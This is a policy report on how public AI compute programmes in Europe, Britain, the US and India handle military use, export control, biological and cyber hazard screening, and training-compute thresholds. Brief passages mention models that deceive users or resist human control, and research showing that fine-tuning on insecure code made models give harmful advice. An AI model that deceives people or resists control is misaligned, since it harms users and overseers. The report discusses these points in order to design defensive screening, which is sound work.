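Discoverer is a supercomputer in Sofia that takes Bulgarian, EuroHPC and commercial projects. Its operator, the consortium PetaSC, bans military work by contract. *Discoverer Acceptable Use Policy (AUP)* (Kolev, 2026) prohibits users from designing, developing or analysing weapons, military systems or "dual-use applications intended for military end-use", and from later applying their results to military purposes.

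PetaSC can make an exception in writing if the law authorises the work, but doesn't expect to do so for its standard types of access. Commercial customers must certify that their work is civilian before they get an account, and PetaSC can audit their use to check. Material changes to a project need written approval.

Users are mostly responsible for export control and must identify controlled software and data before transferring them to the machine. PetaSC can then refuse, quarantine or remove material that breaks the law. But it does not routinely inspect users' datasets, so it will usually depend on what they tell it.

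The ban is clearer than LRZ's list, but it also covers some humanitarian work. A team training a model to find landmines has to analyse weapons, which the policy forbids even if the team only wants to clear farmland. PetaSC would presumably allow the project, but the team would be wise to ask first.

The promise about later use is harder to keep. Non-commercial users have to publish their results, and the contract does not bind readers, who can then apply those results to military purposes.

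| | ACCESS | Isambard-AI | LRZ | Discoverer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges whether export rules apply | User, with employer and host site | User's institution | Principal investigator | User; host can refuse or remove material |
| Military work | No general ban in the policy; open research only | No explicit ban | Declaration against weapons research; basic research exempt | Ban, unless authorised in writing |
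| Team members from embargoed countries | Principal investigator checks for research-security prohibitions | Institution answers for everyone with access | Extra declaration about military use | No access for people or organisations if EU sanctions prohibit it |

### One drone project under each set of rules

Suppose a university team wants 10,000 GPU-hours to train a vision system for rescue drones that will find people stranded by floods and keep them in view. One of the five team members is a Belarusian doctoral student, and the EU, the UK and the US all restrict arms sales to Belarus. The team plans to publish its code and the trained model.

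Under ACCESS, the professor and the university would have to work out whether any of the software is export-controlled and whether the student may see it. If the team starts with public code and publishes its results, it can probably rely on the fundamental research exemption. On Isambard-AI, the university would also be responsible for where the student logs in, and routine remote work could become an export problem if she did it while visiting her parents in Minsk.

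At LRZ, drones are on the list of sensitive topics. The basic-research exemption would be little help, because the team has a practical goal. The professor would have to conclude that flood rescue is not an abusive use of the machine, and sign. Because of the student's citizenship, LRZ would also require the second declaration, that the results have no connection with military use.

The professor could sign that declaration honestly and have reason to worry about it six months later, if a defence company offered to pay for a version that follows vehicles. The professor would then have to tell LRZ about the new topic. On Discoverer, the rescue project is allowed but the defence company's version is not, although most of the code would be the same.

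The two uses could share most of the computing as well. Suppose the team spends 9,500 GPU-hours teaching the model to track moving objects from the air, and another 500 adapting it to people in floodwater. After publication, someone else could adapt it to armoured vehicles in another 500 GPU-hours, which is 20 hours on 25 rented chips. In that case, 95% of the computing behind the military version would have been done on the public machine, without anyone breaking the civilian-use clause while using that machine.

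A clause about intended use will stop an openly military project, but it can't keep civilian drone research from being reused in weapons. The European Commission's *EU Defence Industry Transformation Roadmap* (2025) cites a report that AI navigation raised the hit rate of drones in Ukraine from 10–20% to 70–80%. It also notes that many of the small companies supplying Ukraine's forces have a background in civilian technology.

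### Whether the EU is giving up its civilian focus

The EU has never completely banned defence work on its supercomputers. Article 16(1) of the 2021 law required their use to "focus on civilian applications", which left room for exceptions. The law's preamble allowed cybersecurity applications that might be dual-use. Under Article 17(9), the EU could also request direct access for cases it considered essential to its security and defence.

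In its November 2025 roadmap, the European Commission called for Europe to systematically use civilian research to develop defence technology. According to Defence24's *How the European Commission plans to transform the EU defence industry*, the plan includes easier access to AI Factories and Gigafactories.

The law changed soon afterwards, when the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union adopted *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653* in December 2025. The regulation is meant to steer more of the EU budget towards defence. Its preamble says AI Gigafactories should become "key infrastructure" for expanding AI use in defence technologies. It also describes both AI Factories and Gigafactories as essential for dual-use research and for industries that include defence.

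A preamble explains a law but doesn't create rights, so a weapons company can't use those passages to demand machine time. The binding articles add support for dual-use projects to the objectives of the Digital Europe Programme, which helps pay for EU supercomputers. They also let the EU, in justified cases, exclude foreign-controlled companies from dual-use projects and from the computing capacity those projects pay for.

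Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, still requires research to focus exclusively on civil applications. The new exceptions are for the European Innovation Council Accelerator, which funds young companies. Most of its support can now go to civilian innovations with potential dual uses, and its scheme for growing companies can fund critical defence technologies.

In January 2026 the Council of the European Union removed the words about civilian applications from Article 16(1). The amended article opens the supercomputers to public and private users and still gives priority to publicly funded research, public services and innovation by smaller firms. The security and defence exception in Article 17(9) remains.

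The Council didn't explain the deletion in the amendment's preamble. The same words were already missing from the opinion the European Parliament adopted a month earlier, *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025). Parliament marked its cuts to the Commission's proposal, and this passage has no such mark, so the change probably came from the Commission.

Article 12b(14)(c), another Council provision that was not in Parliament's version, requires EuroHPC's governing board to set specific rules for giving the EU's share of Gigafactory time to projects "related to security". The regulation doesn't define security, so the board will have to decide which projects qualify. These could include protecting a power grid from hackers, running border surveillance or training a model for a missile.

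The decision needs the support of the EU, represented by the Commission, and of at least 55% of the member states in EuroHPC, with 65% of those states' combined population. The Commission can therefore block it, but a single country can't. The rules will cover only the EU's share of the machine time. The regulation doesn't limit a consortium's own customers to civilian work, so a defence company might buy time from the consortium.

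The board doesn't seem to have adopted these rules yet. No decision listed in EuroHPC JU's *Documents* between late July and November 2026 mentions security or defence access in its title. But the board amended its work programme three times in October and November, and the titles of those amendments wouldn't reveal every change.

Kolev published Discoverer's military ban in June 2026, more than four months after the EU dropped the civilian wording from Article 16(1). That wording no longer applies to a Polish start-up that makes target-recognition software for the army, but the company would break the host's contract if it won time on Discoverer and used it. EuroHPC should resolve this conflict before it invites defence companies to apply. It could send them only to machines whose hosts accept military work, or ask hosts to change their terms.

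On balance, the EU has moved from a civilian focus with a defence exception to a law that is neutral between civilian and military use, but it has not yet extended a general invitation to defence companies.

### Defence work in the US, Britain and Asia

The US has less to change, because its Department of Energy has always combined science with defence. The department separates sensitive work from open science mainly by controlling who can access particular sites, data and machines.

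ACCESS excludes confidential research, but its acceptable use policy does not exclude research with military applications. A published study of how to route supply trucks could qualify even if the army paid for it.

Britain's position is less clear. Bristol's terms forbid using Isambard-AI for "violence", which they list alongside theft and drug-trafficking as an illegal or immoral purpose. This looks like a rule against crime rather than a ban on all defence research. The terms also allow work classified as OFFICIAL, the lowest British government classification, which covers most routine government business. Users can handle the more sensitive material within that level if they protect it themselves.

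A British defence researcher might therefore be able to use Isambard-AI for unclassified work, but would still have to make the results freely available. That requirement probably excludes more military projects than the ban on violence does. The Trusted Research principles address the risk that a foreign partner might misuse or take British research, and don't prevent a British team from working for the British army.

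India doesn't appear to have a general civilian-only policy either, since the defence sector is among the intended users of Soket AI's national model. This doesn't show whether an ordinary user could rent subsidised chips for military work. India and Japan both have export-control laws that cover technology as well as goods, so their researchers can face the same questions about foreign colleagues as researchers in Europe do. Host sites in either country may not divide the work of answering those questions as LRZ or Bristol does.

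### A dangerous civilian project can pass

Export-control and civilian-use rules mostly concern armies, embargoed countries and items on control lists. An American virologist's project to predict which mutations help a virus spread may involve none of these, because the work is civilian, the team could be all US citizens, and the results are meant for publication.

Under ACCESS, this project is lawful, open research. If a German colleague proposed it at LRZ, it wouldn't be research on biological weapons and might well count as basic research. With no team member from an embargoed country, the second declaration wouldn't apply. The project would also comply with Discoverer's ban on military use. Applicants could answer truthfully in all three cases, and the model could still help someone cause an epidemic.

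Export-control lists include some pathogens and related technology, so a project that uses them may need a licence. But a new, unlisted model could pass, and so could one that falls under the exemption for basic research. The rescue drone is much less dangerous, but it would get more attention at LRZ because drones are on its list.

LRZ could add a question to the form that project leaders already sign, asking whether the results could help anyone, including a civilian, to cause serious harm. Most project leaders would need only a minute to answer. The centre would then need someone who could understand the difficult answers and had the authority to delay a project.

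## Screening for biological, cyber and advanced-AI hazards

Hazard screening means reviewing whether a project could create a dangerous capability, regardless of who the applicant is. In AI research, the main concerns are models that could help someone design a harmful virus, bacterium or toxin, and tools that could carry out cyberattacks with little human help. Another concern is general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, that could give expert help with either kind of attack, deceive their users or resist human control.

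A screener needs to know what kind of system a project will produce, because the possible safeguards differ. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats general-purpose models, biological data and specialised biological tools as separate problems. A company can train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, but a model that only scores mutations works the same way for a vaccine developer and an attacker, so someone has to consider the danger before training or control who gets the model afterwards.

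### Small projects can matter

Recent work by small teams suggests that the largest AI companies are not the only developers whose models can be dangerous, even though these companies have far more computing power than a typical public allocation provides.

In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, reported that they had used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses don't infect people, and the developers of the underlying models had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. Training those models took a lot of computing, but adapting them to one family of viruses, as the team did, takes much less.

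The MalInstructCoder project, which used NAIRR to study hidden malicious code in AI coding assistants, is a similar case in cybersecurity. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a small amount of extra training, on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws, led general-purpose models to sometimes give harmful advice in conversations unrelated to code.

All three teams were doing legitimate research, and their results help people who work on defences. The virus designers needed a laboratory and skilled biologists as well as a model, so this work does not show that a small team could build a weapon from a model alone. Still, the three projects show that a team's size is a poor guide to whether its plans should be reviewed.

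In an open letter on DNA orders, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and others warned of a real possibility that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons "will meaningfully erode", according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

### What the programmes ask

None of the programmes covered here publishes a question for all applicants about biological, cyber or advanced-AI hazards. Some ask about ethics in general, but an applicant can answer at length without mentioning any hazards.

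In its first call, the NAIRR Pilot told applicants to identify any restrictions on their project, such as export-controlled code, proprietary data or health records. As part of their estimate of computing and storage, applicants also had to list the public datasets they needed and explain how they would use them. A virologist would have had to mention viral data there. Applicants had to give each team member's citizenship, but they weren't asked whether their results could be dangerous.

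The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2024/1732* (2024) restricted access to EuroHPC's AI supercomputers to proposals for "trustworthy and ethical" AI in line with EU values, but it didn't define those words or say who should check that proposals comply. According to the European Parliament's *EuroHPC initiative for start-ups to boost European leadership in trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Parliament's version had called for support from the Ethics Appraisal Mechanism, the review process for the Horizon Europe research programme. The Council's final text doesn't mention this mechanism.

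This clause could give EuroHPC a legal basis for hazard screening, because a model that helps people make biological weapons would not be ethical AI. So far, the published criteria for its calls don't include such a check. In a 2024 call, EuroHPC required applicants to promise not to use their results for military purposes, but didn't ask for a similar promise about other harmful uses.

Host sites can end up relying on ethics reviews that never took place. The policy Kolev wrote for Discoverer, the Bulgarian supercomputer, requires users to follow recognised research ethics and meet their home institution's requirements for ethics review. Universities usually have an ethics committee, but start-ups often don't, and those without one can comply without any outsider seeing their plan.

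Britain's larger AIRR routes come closest to screening for hazards, because ethics is one of their criteria. In its guidance for the Innovator route, UKRI asked about the "relevant" considerations without listing any, so applicants choose what to discuss. A team working on viruses could write only about patient privacy and electricity use, and a reviewer with no background in biosecurity might find the answer thorough.

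UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) made engineering biology a priority in its November 2025 AI for Science call and appointed panellists with expertise in AI, science and high-performance computing. The panel may well include a biologist, but the call didn't require anyone with biosecurity experience.

### The US policy on dangerous biology

If a compute programme doesn't ask about hazards, general research rules might still apply. The most detailed are US rules on biological research. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a biological agent more harmful, for example by helping it spread or resist treatment.

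The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued in July 2026, followed from that order. It prohibits federal funding for work with a biological agent if the work has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more transmissible, weakening immunity to it and recreating an extinct one.

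Before applying for federal money, principal investigators must state in writing whether their work meets or might meet the definition. If it might, they write a risk-benefit analysis with a review committee at their institution. The committee needs at least five members with expertise in the life sciences. If the funder is interested, the project goes to an independent national body, which should give its recommendation within 90 days. The body can also audit up to 25% of the statements in which researchers reported no such risk. A deliberately false statement can lead to a five-year ban from federal life sciences funding.

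The policy exempts most AI projects on viruses from what would otherwise be a serious hazard screen. It allows purely computational research, even if it designs new biological agents, as long as no "entity of concern" (a country, institution or person that the government considers a risk) takes part. For these projects, it is another rule about which participants to trust. An American team can use federal money to build a model by itself, but not to build the same model with a laboratory in a country of concern.

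The policy applies again if the team plans to make a biological agent that the model designed. A strict rule is sensible at that stage, because a design on a computer can't infect anyone. But by then the team may have published the model, and its next user may not depend on federal money.

Whether the policy applies also depends on funding. It defines an award as "the provision of funds", so an allocation of machine time probably doesn't count as one. However, institutions that receive federal life sciences funding must assess all their life sciences research, including bioinformatics, whoever pays for it. A university virologist whose only support is a NAIRR allocation may therefore have to assess the project, and would normally find that the policy allows it. A start-up with no federal funding doesn't have to assess its research, although the policy strongly encourages it to.

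This gap for private work is long-standing. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) describes privately funded research as generally outside federal oversight, apart from rules on possessing, using and transferring certain dangerous agents and toxins. Computational work was already treated lightly in 2024, when the U.S. Government's dual-use policy covered computational models only in voluntary guidance. The White House has promised an interagency group to monitor how AI and biology are combining, so the rules may change.

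The new system may also be late. The policy gave funding agencies 120 days to publish guidance. *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, repeats that deadline. Counted from the policy's date, the period ended on 17 November, and NIH doesn't appear to have published its guidance by early December. But elsewhere the policy allows 180 days, which would move the deadline to January.

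### Other rules on hazardous research

Biosafety committees at American institutions are unlikely to fill the gap in screening. NIH (2026) proposed in August to extend their work from genetically modified material to a wider range of biohazards, but only for research "in laboratory settings". The committees would therefore not review a team that trains a model and never handles a sample.

A separate US policy covers orders for synthetic DNA, which many people would need to turn a computer design into a living agent. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the rules the White House issued in November 2026. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy from suppliers that check their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't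 cover privately funded buyers, so a start-up could design a sequence on a publicly funded computer and order it from a supplier that doesn't screen orders.

The EU's questions for grant applicants suit computational work much better. The AI ethics checklist in the European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) deals mostly with bias, human control and effects on society. But Horizon Europe applicants must also consider harm from "plausible alternative uses" of their system. In a separate table on security, they report work that could contribute to biological weapons or that criminals could adapt.

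The European Commission's *Potential misuse of research* (2021) adds questions that would apply to almost any hazard. Applicants should consider whether their methods or knowledge could harm people if modified, and what would happen if they "ended up in the wrong hands". One of its examples is a study of weaknesses in airport security, which could help an airport fix its defences or help someone plan an attack. The same reasoning applies to a tool that finds flaws in software.

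A security or ethics review can add requirements to the grant agreement, and the Commission can reduce or end the grant of a team that breaks them. But this process is for grants, and a company that asks EuroHPC only for machine time doesn't appear to go through it.

Britain has a similar gap. The research councils for biology and medicine, both part of UKRI, ask grant applicants to consider how others might misuse their work, but a company can apply to AIRR without such a grant.

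In Asia, the rules that apply regardless of funding mostly concern organisms and laboratories. India's 1989 rules on hazardous microorganisms and genetically engineered organisms require institutions that work with them, including companies, to set up a biosafety committee. Singapore controls who may possess listed agents and toxins. China's 2021 Biosecurity Law goes further by sorting biotechnology research into risk levels and requiring approval or registration for the riskier work, but it is unclear how much purely computational research it covers.

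| Rule | Purely computational work | Work without a grant |
|---|---|---|
| US life sciences policy | Allowed unless an entity of concern is involved | Institutions with federal life sciences funding must assess it; others are only encouraged to |
| NIH's draft biosafety policy | Not covered | Covered at NIH-supported institutions |
| US DNA screening policy | Not covered until someone orders DNA | Covers buyers with federal life sciences funding |
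| EU misuse and security questions | Covered | Not covered |
| India's 1989 rules | Aimed at organisms and cells | Covered |

Cyber and advanced-AI projects have even fewer outside checks than biology projects. None of the American rules in the table is written for them, and among the non-American entries, only the EU's questions are broad enough to cover them.

### A start-up with a model of viral proteins

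Suppose a six-person start-up wants 4,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 100 GPUs for 40 hours. It plans to train a model on viral proteins to predict which mutations help a virus escape human antibodies, so that vaccine makers can prepare for them. The founders are honest, but a model that works well could also help someone make a virus more dangerous.

In the US, the start-up needs a federal grant to qualify for NAIRR. If NIH funded this project, the company may already have had to make a written statement about gain-of-function research. If the grant was for unrelated software, probably nobody has asked about it. At least two reviewers then read the three-page proposal and consider whether the plan is feasible and the arithmetic is correct. A reviewer who happens to know virology might object. The matching committee or the host site could also decline the project, although they have no published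 instructions to look for this problem.

In the EU, the request is well below the 50,000 GPU-hour limit for the Fast Lane, where EuroHPC JU promises approval within four working days. If the request also fits the limits for Playground access, EuroHPC JU will check only eligibility and technical feasibility, and can give access within two working days. An employee who noticed the risk could use the requirement for ethical AI to ask for more information, but would have little time to consult a virologist.

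In Britain, the start-up would apply to AIRR's Gateway route, where one member of staff reads the application. The criteria are novelty, useful outputs and support for government policy. A model that helps vaccine makers does well on all three, so the features that make the project hazardous also help it win compute. The start-up would have to discuss ethics only if it asked for at least 50,000 GPU-hours in a round like the UK government's 2026 open access call.

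In India, officials check the start-up's documents when it registers. The start-up then submits a proposal, and IndiaAI approves the request automatically because it is below the 5,000 GPU-hour threshold. At the average bid price, the computing costs 460,000 rupees, and the government could pay 184,000 of that for a project whose proposal no official has read. IndiaAI also mentions regular audits, but presents them as a security measure.

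| Programme | Who reads the request | What they consider | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | At least two reviewers, then a matching committee | Fit, feasibility, need, experience, resource estimate | A reviewer, the committee or the host site |
| EuroHPC Playground or Fast Lane | Staff | Eligibility and technical feasibility on Playground | EuroHPC or the host site, within two to four working days |
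| AIRR Gateway | One member of staff | Novelty, outputs and benefits, fit with policy | The reader, or UKRI at the final decision |
| IndiaAI | Possibly nobody | Eligibility documents at registration | An official at registration, or an auditor later |

The start-up would probably get its machine time from all four programmes. That may be the right decision, because early warning of dangerous mutations could save many lives. But nobody would have compared that benefit with the risk, or asked whether a less dangerous design could provide most of it.

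### A workable screening procedure

A programme could start with a short questionnaire for every applicant:

- Will you train or adapt a model on data about toxins or about organisms that cause disease?
- Will your system search for security flaws in software or try to exploit them?
- Will you remove a general model's safeguards, or make it better at acting without supervision?
- Does anyone plan to make or alter a biological agent based on the results?
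- Who will be able to use the finished model?
- Has an ethics, security or biosafety committee reviewed this project?

Most of these questions are factual, because applicants can answer factual questions more consistently than a question about whether their work is dangerous. Under the July policy, researchers have to make a harder judgement. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy, scientists complained that the policy's wording is too vague for them to know in advance whether an experiment would break the rules. The Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter regulation, thought the policy could prove too permissive or too strict.

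If an applicant answers no to all of the first four questions, the application continues as normal. IndiaAI could keep automatic approval for these cases. If any answer is yes, a trained staff member reads the proposal within two working days and clears the obvious false alarms. For example, a hospital that wants to sort X-rays of patients with pneumonia might answer yes to the question about disease, but its model wouldn't help anyone make a pathogen.

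Staff should also read a random sample of proposals from people who answered no, as the US review body can do with researchers' statements. This would catch some careless answers and give dishonest applicants a reason to worry. Staff need enough training to recognise when to ask an expert in virology or hacking.

The remaining applications go to two experts, one in the hazard and one in AI, who have ten working days to reply. Both are necessary because a virologist may not know how easily someone could adapt a trained model, and an AI researcher may not know which predictions about a virus matter. The July policy names more than a dozen kinds of expertise for its national review body, from microbiology to law enforcement. AI isn't among them, although the body can add other fields.

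Few programmes receive enough difficult cases to employ full-time experts on these hazards, but several programmes could share them. NSF could maintain one group for NAIRR and ACCESS, and EuroHPC could maintain another for all its host sites. In Britain, the AI Security Institute would be an obvious source of help. Leaving the job to the applicants who review each other's proposals in AIRR's larger calls would be a mistake, because UKRI would be sending the details of a hazardous project to about five competitors.

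The experts advise, and a named official at the programme decides. Most difficult cases should probably be approved with conditions. The European Commission's suggestions for reducing misuse include dummy data, safety training, an independent adviser and publishing only part of the results. Another option is managed access, in which approved people can use a model or dataset but the public can't download it.

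The experts might first ask the viral-protein start-up which viruses it needs. The programme could then release 400 of the 4,000 GPU-hours for a test on a virus that doesn't infect people. If the method works, the company would get the rest, on condition that it leaves out the viruses of greatest concern, agrees in advance who can use the model, and reports any plan for laboratory work. The company would lose a few weeks and some data but could still build a product.

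The official should refuse an application only if no reasonable conditions would make the risk acceptable, and should explain any refusal in writing. The applicant could appeal to people who took no part in the decision, with a deadline of perhaps 15 working days. The July policy doesn't describe an appeal for researchers whose projects the national body advises against. Compute programmes should allow appeals, because an expert can misread a three-page proposal and a start-up may have no other affordable way to do the work.

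### Cost, false alarms and disagreement

None of the programmes appears to have published figures on what a hazard screen would cost or how often its reviewers notice a hazard. As a rough illustration, suppose a programme receives 1,000 applications a year, of which five deserve serious concern. Its screening questionnaire catches four of those five and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, or about 50. Staff would have to review about 54 flagged applications, of which about one in 14 is a real concern.

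If checking each form takes ten minutes, the programme spends 167 hours checking forms. Spending an hour on each flagged application adds 54 hours, and spending an hour on each of 50 others chosen at random adds 50. If staff then send 18 cases to two experts, who each spend four hours on a case, that adds 144 hours. The total is 415 hours, or about a quarter of one person's working year. Even if the real figure were four times as high, screening would be a small amount of work for a programme that gives away millions of GPU-hours.

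The burden on applicants could be much larger if the programme handles false alarms badly. 虎嗅网 reported that US agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025 over possible gain-of-function research, and that about half of them concerned tuberculosis. Critics objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the suspended work was on antibodies and did not directly involve altering a pathogen. Under NIH's July notice, projects in this group stay paused until the agency has its own rules, so some have already lost more than a year.

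Nobody has published a final judgement on all 40 projects, so those suspensions can't be used to calculate an error rate. Officials stopped the work before they had designed the review. To avoid this, a compute programme should have its experts and deadlines ready before it flags anyone. It could also let flagged applicants use a small part of their allocation for harmless preparation, such as installing software.

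Experts will also disagree. In a 2018 study by Elizabeth Pier and colleagues, 43 reviewers assessed 25 NIH grant applications, with several reviewers for each, and those who read the same application showed no agreement. The reviewers were judging scientific quality, and the proposals were fairly similar, since NIH had eventually funded all 25. Still, it would be optimistic to assume that two experts will agree about something as uncertain as the future misuse of a model. When they disagree, a third expert should read the proposal, and the official should record the disagreement instead of averaging their ratings.

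DNA suppliers have an easier screening task than compute allocation offices, because they can compare each order with sequences that scientists already know to be dangerous. An allocation office has only a few pages about a model that doesn't exist yet, so a low error rate in DNA screening wouldn't show that compute screening works. But the government's method of testing DNA screening would also work for compute screening. According to NTI, the National Institute of Standards and Technology will run mock attacks on suppliers and their screening software to see what gets through.

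A compute programme could do the same by adding ten invented hazardous proposals to the normal queue each year, without telling staff which ones they are. If staff miss four, the programme can find out whether the questionnaire failed, the staff needed more training or the experts misjudged the risk. Also adding ten harmless proposals on alarming subjects, such as a model that sorts old papers about smallpox, would test for false alarms.

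## Using the size of an allocation to decide which projects need closer review

A hazard questionnaire relies on applicants to describe their work accurately. The size of a request is easier to check, because the allocation office already has the number and applicants can't understate it without getting less machine time. EU law similarly singles out some AI models by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, often written in FLOP (floating-point operations). An allocation office can estimate training compute from GPU-hours.

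### From GPU-hours to training compute

The formula multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × seconds × operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves. Chips spend a lot of time waiting for data or for each other, so 40% is a reasonable assumption for a well-run job. An H100-class chip can do about a quadrillion (10¹⁵) operations a second, so one GPU-hour provides about 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations.

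| Published limit | GPU-hours | Operations, if one model uses them all |
|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI, automatic approval | Under 5,000 | 7 × 10²¹ |
| AIRR Gateway (UKRI) | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10²² |
| Fast Lane (EuroHPC JU) | 50,000 | 7 × 10²² |
| AIRR Innovator | 150,000 | 2 × 10²³ |
| AIRR AI for Science (UKRI) | 1,000,000 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| AIRR open access | 1,400,000 | 2 × 10²⁴ |

The result depends heavily on the chip. NVIDIA's older A100 has about a third of the H100's top speed, and its newer B200 has more than twice as much. The largest typical INCITE award on Frontier is about 8 million GPU-hours, which would come to 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations on H100s. But Frontier's AMD chips have a top speed of only about 3.8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the true figure is nearer 4.4 × 10²⁴. An office that assumed H100 speeds would wrongly place this award above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold.

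These figures are also upper limits, because few projects use their whole allocation to train one model. In the NAIRR example of 100 training runs at 500 GPU-hours each, the award provides 7 × 10²² operations, but each run uses 1% of that. The office should ask applicants for the size of their largest single run as well as the total. Most applicants have to work that out anyway to justify their request.

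### Where allocations fall against legal thresholds

Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ operations and can generate language, or produce images or video from text. Reaching 10²³ operations takes about 69,000 H100 GPU-hours, which is more than a Fast Lane award but less than half the Innovator maximum.

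The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations pose systemic risk, meaning they could do large-scale harm across the EU. Reaching that threshold takes about 6.9 million GPU-hours, which is most of the 8 million available to all the winners of Britain's AI for Science call combined.

The Commission's draft set the lower indicator at 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), low enough for a single Gateway award to cross it. The Commission raised the figure because its examples of smaller models came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative of the models the law should cover. That is sensible for a law about products on the market, but the indicator therefore leaves out much of the work that public compute programmes support. An office shouldn't treat a model's falling below the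 indicator as evidence that the model is safe.

Past American thresholds were mostly higher. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule from the last days of the Biden administration, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). President Biden's 2023 AI order, since revoked, required companies to report models above the same threshold, or above 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

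Even the lower figure would have missed an important biological model. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each unit of data. The Arc Institute's first Evo model has about 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion letters of DNA, so its training took about 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly one Gateway award and an eighth of the old American threshold. Evo was one of the models that the Stanford and Arc researchers adapted to design working viruses. The largest version of its successor, Evo 2, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters, which took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than the open access maximum.

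### What a whole machine can do

The table shows how long different machines would take to reach each threshold if they had H100-class chips, ran at 40% utilisation and trained one model without interruption.

| Machine | Chips | 10²³ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 13 hours | 53 days | 531 days |
| EU's 17% share of a Gigafactory | 12,750 | 5 hours | 23 days | 227 days |
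| Jupiter | About 24,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 121 days |
| Smallest permitted Gigafactory | 75,000 | 56 minutes | 4 days | 39 days |

Ordinary British AIRR awards are currently too small to train a model from scratch using more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Training one on Isambard-AI would mean shutting out every other user for nearly two months.

The Gigafactories will change this. A company given the EU's whole share of one Gigafactory could pass 10²⁵ FLOP in just over three weeks. The consortium's own customers could do it in under six days if they used the 66% that the public buyers may not control. A Gigafactory can spread over several locations, but EuroHPC requires at least one site to meet the minimum size alone, so splitting the facility wouldn't prevent a single run from using 75,000 chips. An office that reviews only publicly funded requests would miss even the largest private ones.

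### Less compute goes further each year

Training compute has become a weaker guide to what a model can do. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan released data on how Anthropic trains its Claude models, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Past American thresholds for general models would have missed these models.

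In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the effect depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. Nesov guessed that matching Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, would still take about 10²⁶ operations with the latest methods, or 69 million GPU-hours. That is far beyond any award in the table of published limits. If Nesov is right, a size limit can still keep people from building the strongest general models on a public machine, but not weaker ones that are dangerous in a particular field.

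The compute needed for a given ability is also falling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the results of many tests on a common scale and estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. Suppose some dangerous ability takes 10²⁵ operations today, the sixfold trend continues, and renting a chip still costs £2 an hour.

| Years from now | Operations needed | GPU-hours | Cost |
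|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 6.9 million | £13.9 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 million | £2.3 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²³ | 193,000 | £390,000 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²² | 32,000 | £64,000 |

After one year, the project would fit within the open access maximum. After three, it would fit within a Fast Lane award.

The decline may be slower for academic projects. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help little or even do harm in small training runs, and become valuable only in large ones. A team with 10,000 GPU-hours might therefore gain much less than sixfold a year. I am wary of any threshold that depends on the exact rate.

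Legislators have a harder problem because, as computing grows, more models exceed any fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising their thresholds. But a higher threshold misses more of the models that have become capable with less compute.

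Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a lower regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The investor David Sacks objected that a draft US bill with that threshold would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported. An allocation office can set a much lower threshold than a legislature, because crossing it might mean only that a staff member spends an hour reading the proposal.

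### Adapted models and commercial credits

The biggest weakness of a size trigger is that a team can start with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, instead of training its own. The team can then give that model some extra training, called fine-tuning.

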